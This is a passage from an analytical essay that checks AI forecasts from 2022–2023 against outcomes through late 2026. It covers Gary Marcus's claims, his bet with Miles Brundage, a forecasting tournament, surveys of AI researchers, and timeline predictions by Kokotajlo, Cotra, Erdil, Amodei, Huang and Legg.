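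Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. Claude marked 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, but 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt found the strongest evidence against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Marcus made more such claims as that evidence grew.

The biggest fault is that nobody can check how Claude reached a verdict, because Goldblatt's program didn't save its reasons or sources. Claude had marked as supported a claim that "Level 2" self-driving was nowhere near ready for real-world complexity, and one commenter thought Waymo contradicted it. But Level 2 means that a human driver has to supervise, which isn't true of Waymo's taxis, so Claude was probably right. A saved explanation would have settled this quickly. Goldblatt conceded the point, and also that using an LLM to judge claims about LLMs is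 circular. If Claude's grades are unreliable, that supports one of Marcus's main claims.

ChatGPT's method has a different weakness. AI companies rarely publish documents that confirm their critics' complaints.

Repetition also distorts the totals. If a writer makes one correct claim 40 times and ten different false claims once each, 80% of the claims are correct, but the writer was right about only one of eleven things. Marcus repeats himself a lot, as most newsletter writers do. Repetition can also lower his score, because the 63 bubble claims are largely about one event.

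Some of the claims marked "supported" are ones that hardly anyone would dispute. Commenters' examples included "loads of things scale, but not at all" and a remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains of argument, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus had used it to support a false one. This would be hard to automate, but it would address his critics' main complaint, that he goes from obvious facts about LLMs to conclusions that don't follow.

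### Three predictions graded again

Marcus's prediction that fluent hallucinations would be "common, and easily induced" held for GPT-4, the model he was writing about. It would be much less accurate about the best models of late 2026, at least on everyday questions. For 2025, he predicted that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI", which is true as long as any remain. Marcus counts both predictions as successes, while critics point to the falling error rates. Claude's 57% combines claims from four different years, some much bolder than others.

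The graders would disagree more about his prediction that 2024 would bring no large advance. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, so Marcus marked himself right, and an AI grader checking company announcements would probably do the same. But o1-preview came out in September and easily beat GPT-4 on the disguised planning tasks. Marcus added an asterisk to his grade for o3, which the public couldn't yet use, but o1-preview was the stronger counterexample and had been available for three months. He thought models like o1 were good where developers could generate high-quality training data, and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. That was reasonable at the time, but it still describes a large advance in mathematics and planning, so the prediction is *mixed*.

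In 2023 Marcus suggested that OpenAI might someday be seen as the WeWork of AI. WeWork is the office-rental company that lost billions of dollars of investors' money. He marked this claim as not confirmed, and added that OpenAI was "far from out of the woods". Claude marked many of his bubble claims as contradicted, apparently because no crash had come by March 2026. Neither verdict seems right for the WeWork claim, because a claim about what might happen someday is *untestable*, and the lack of a crash so far can't contradict it. Marcus also doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. That claim was testable, and it *failed*.

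### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made a much more precise claim in December 2024, when he bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

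If p is the chance that AI can do eight tasks, the bet is worth taking for Brundage when

2,000p > 20,000(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus comes out ahead at anything lower, so his side of the bet says little about how confident he is. In early January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

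A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a success doesn't require a finished product. Systems can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems are not allowed. Neither man appears to have published a count yet. The right-hand column is a rough estimate from the evidence on agents, hallucinations and mathematics.

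| Task | Could AI do it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear, as models were still weak at video in mid-2025 |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Probably |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Probably, with web search |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Unclear |
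| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably, with the newest models |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear, because "bug-free" is very strict |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No good evidence |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguably, if mathematics counts |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably |

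A generous judge might therefore pass five or six tasks already. The last task became easier after the bet began, because Marcus and Brundage responded to objections from the mathematician Daniel Litt by limiting it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries. Success now means converting 20 papers out of 20.

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two tasks. If it fails at the book and the screenplay, it has to succeed at all eight others. Even if each of those had a 90% chance, and they were independent, he would win only 43% of the time. Success at one task probably makes success at the others more likely, which would help him, but 91% still looks too high. The bet is *not yet due*. Marcus could win it even if AI has transformed science but can't write a great screenplay.

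### Claude Code and the case for hybrids

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs of the kind that dominated early AI. In April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code leaked, he announced in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that neurosymbolic AI had arrived. He described a central file of 3,167 lines, largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He wrote that Anthropic had gone exactly where he had spent 25 years telling the field to go, and that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. A month later he called Claude Code's success "complete vindication".

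Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than an LLM. It runs programs, searches files and uses the results, which helps a lot. GPT-4, for example, did much better on SWE-bench once researchers let it search files and run code.

But if-then rules are in nearly all software, so finding them around an LLM doesn't show that they are responsible for its success. One of Marcus's readers noted that OpenAI was already using simple text matching to filter GPT-3's output. AutoGPT is a better comparison, because it had much the same loop around GPT-4 and still achieved little. Both the rules and the models have improved since then, and several models can now solve long planning tasks without tools. Better LLMs probably explain more of the difference than Marcus allows.

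In his 2022 essay, Marcus also asked for more than tools, writing that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Claude Code, however, has an LLM at its core. Marcus partly accepts this, since he calls neurosymbolic AI only the starting point and still wants explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models added.

Marcus now describes his most famous claim, from the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, more narrowly than his critics do. In a 2026 post, he says it meant that scaling LLMs alone would not produce AGI, and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. Developers did add tools, and much of the progress after GPT-4 came from something other than size, so this version has *held* so far. But the title was about deep learning, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so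 the claim *failed* if it is read as saying that deep learning was running out of progress.

Marcus remains doubtful about AI's near-term effect on work. In April 2026, Fortune published his *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*. His warnings about safety have become more urgent. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued that companies can't be left to police themselves. A week later, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his prediction that AI would cost lives. A system doesn't have to be clever to do a lot of damage, so his fear of LLMs is consistent with his low opinion of them, though some people find the combination odd. He had already called GPT-4 a bull in a china shop in 2022.

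## Forecasts with dates and probabilities

Marcus attached numbers to few of his claims, so graders can disagree about how they turned out. Other people gave dates or probabilities in 2022 and 2023, which makes their mistakes easier to measure. Most of them expected AI to become good at tests and mathematics much later than it did. Some forecasts overestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it, while others underestimated it.

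### A tournament that ended just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to learn whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. They published the forecasts in July 2023.

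By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three were about how well AI would score on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

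| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The superforecasters' score for the Olympiad is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than both groups.

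The four results weren't independent, because better LLMs raised all the scores at once. The superforecasters and the experts each made one large mistake about LLMs, which counted against them on all four questions. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

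The tournament's forecasters had some excuse, because none of them had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4. But they had a warning during the tournament, when forecasts made in 2021 for the same kinds of test turned out to be far too low.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake either. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

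Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular, where assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

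One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't. So far, the people most accurate on the short-term questions haven't differed noticeably from the others in their views on the long-term risks.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

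*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a much larger group. In October 2023 the researchers offered $50 for a response to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about four of the survey's 39 tasks. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

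"Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. This standard is easy to meet, since a task that a lab did in October 2026 was feasible by then at the latest, and arguably a year earlier.

Most of the years below come from the survey's report. The date for Python code comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The right-hand column is a judgment based on the evidence about mathematics, agents and robots.

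| Task | Even odds by | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification | 2025 | Feasible by 2023 or 2024 |
| Download an open LLM and improve it with further training | 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 | Probably feasible |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2033 at the latest | Almost certainly feasible |
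| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open software | 2033 at the latest | Probably feasible |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not feasible |
| Do a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Largely feasible |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Done |

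The researchers' forecasts were a few years too late for coding and more than two decades too late for mathematics. The mathematics task required AI to choose a problem from a list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve it without further human input. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture probably meets that condition better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which involved much more human guidance.

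The entry on theorems for journals is less certain. The task included thinking of the theorems as well as proving them, but most of the famous results of 2026 settled questions people had already asked.

A researcher who gave even odds for 2050 also gave a small chance to 2026. But if the group had been well calibrated, surprises of this size should have been rare, and some tasks should have proved much harder than expected. It is too early to find many tasks that proved harder, because most of the forecast dates haven't arrived.

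The respondents seem to have thought their own work was unusually hard to automate. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, they named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other category. According to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. That forecast isn't due yet, and AI still can't do the whole job. But 5% looks low now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them.

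The survey's wording strongly affected the answers. On average, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. It's hard to see how machines could do every task 69 years before they could do every job. Even for tasks, people who chose the years themselves put the date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A gap of two or three years between the survey's forecast and reality, as with Python code, is therefore too small to mean much, though a gap of 24 years is harder to explain by the wording.

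The surveys didn't get steadily better either. The date for simple Python code improved from about 2027 in the 2022 survey to 2025 in the 2023 survey. Between those surveys, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. But the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares the 2023 survey with one from 2016. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in both. The Putnam seems to have been an exception. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists its date as 2051, apparently from the 2016 survey.

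### Four, thirteen or forty years

In November 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs people can do entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40. Their medians therefore fall in about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

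None of these dates has passed, so all three forecasts are *not yet due*. Kokotajlo's currently looks the most doubtful, because agents still fail at most freelance projects.

Their short-term expectations are easier to check. In the discussion, published as *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which a lab would release a model in early 2024 that could look at a screen and output keystrokes and mouse clicks. By that autumn, the lab would have trained it into a general assistant that people could leave working in the background, and the excitement would be like a second ChatGPT launch.

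Anthropic released a model that could use a computer in this way in October 2024, and OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025. Kokotajlo later wrote that some of his stages had come true a few months late. He also said the scenario was a thought experiment and not his median forecast, though his median for AGI was only about a year later. It would be unfair to call the scenario a failed prediction, but the delays suggest he expected things slightly too soon.

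Cotra wrote afterwards that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she had also expected AI to become good enough at booking flights and restaurants for her to use it before it could do coding tasks of an hour or more, and the coding came first. She noted that she had "once again" overestimated how much people who weren't programmers would use AI.

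Erdil also underestimated the speed of progress on some measures. A reply in the same comments, apparently his, says progress in mathematics and revenue was two or three times as fast as he had expected. But it says AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks was still roughly on trend, which was a reason not to shorten his timeline by as much.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also found something they could bet on. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had ideas for machine-learning experiments that he needed engineers to build. He thought AI would probably be able to replace those engineers within four years, which means by November 2027. Erdil, by Kokotajlo's account, thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. The coding agents of 2026 can already write and debug experiments like the simple ones Kokotajlo had in mind, so he has very likely won, or will soon.

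A more sceptical commenter argued that a week-long software project needs long-term memory and a way to explore, make mistakes and go back, and that LLMs had neither. The commenter thought add-ons such as searchable notes or AutoGPT's loop were too rigid to provide them. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would need both, but expected major progress within one to three years and said he would admit to being totally wrong if it hadn't come within four.

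Training has since improved both abilities a lot, but METR has not reliably measured a time horizon as long as a 40-hour working week. The commenter was too doubtful about this progress, but may still be right that AI won't replace nearly all remote workers by late 2027.

### What Amodei, Huang and Legg promised

In August 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years someone might be able to talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought the main thing that could prevent this was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. He added that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, a qualification that is lost when people shorten his forecast to "human-level AI in two or three years", as they often do.

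Amodei's forecast had *held* by August 2026. Nobody seems to have formally tested it with hour-long conversations, but models could discuss almost any subject at the level of an educated person and made few factual mistakes in ordinary conversation. The forecast would have failed if he had meant that AI would do everything an educated person can do at work.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. At a New York Times event in November 2023, he said that AGI could arrive within five years if it meant software that could complete tests of basic intelligence in a way "fairly competitive" with a normal person.

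Huang's definition sets a much lower standard for AGI than most people have in mind. AI has already met it on written tests. But Huang didn't list the tests, and in mid-2025 AI was still far behind people on some simple questions about video. His forecast is *not yet due*, and will probably come true on his own definition. We can infer almost nothing from it about whether AI will be able to do people's jobs by November 2028.

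Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the "cognitive things that people can typically do". This is a harder test than Huang's, because AI would fail it if there were even one ordinary mental task it couldn't do. Legg had published nearly the same date on his blog in 2011, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war.

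Legg's forecast is also *not yet due*. A single 50% forecast can't score very badly, whatever happens, but it can still be useful. The researchers surveyed in the same month gave AI only a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027. Their forecast included physical work, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Legg expected AI to develop much faster than they did.

The developers did better than the researchers here, although the three statements are too few and too famous to be a fair sample. Suleyman was also a developer, and his forecasts about hallucinations and model size failed. Amodei benefited most from describing a specific, fairly modest ability and listing some things it did not include.

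### Benchmarks, money and public attention

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the start of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 respondents' answers with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
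| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
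| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close on average, with misses in both directions. They were easier to make than the tournament's because they looked only one year ahead instead of two or three. OpenAI also announced o3 during the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so some forecasters had already seen more than half of the year's progress.

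They weren't typical either. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, compared with 2047 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the benchmarks than the others in their group.

The revenue forecast was the biggest surprise. Even these enthusiasts guessed only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

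They made the opposite mistake about public concern. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, because they thought people would lose jobs and worry about AI safety.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for a forecast of 50% each time. The forecasters had doubted that models would give a beginner much real help in making a weapon.

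The forecasts erred in different directions on benchmarks and on real-world effects, and the real-world errors also differed in direction. Companies spent more on AI than expected, but the personal assistant Cotra predicted came late, and the public took little notice of AI. These outcomes may be compatible, because much of the early demand came from programmers and businesses, and a company can spend heavily on coding agents while most voters hardly notice.

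Kokotajlo's later forecasts were too fast rather than too slow. In April 2025, he and several others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) found that AI progress was moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario predicted. At 80%, an event the scenario placed two years away would take two and a half years. That error is small compared with the researchers' 24-year error on mathematics, though the scenario covered a much shorter period.

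Cotra came third out of the 421 people who forecast 2025, but she evidently didn't foresee the next year's sudden acceleration, and her forecast of METR's time horizons for 2026 soon looked much too low.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from the tournament. In 2022, they were more sceptical than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert expects this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

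Even these forecasts may be too cautious. All three groups expected that, at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would be between three and four hours long. In May, seven months before that date, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. At the usual ratio between METR's 80% and 50% horizons, that already corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours.
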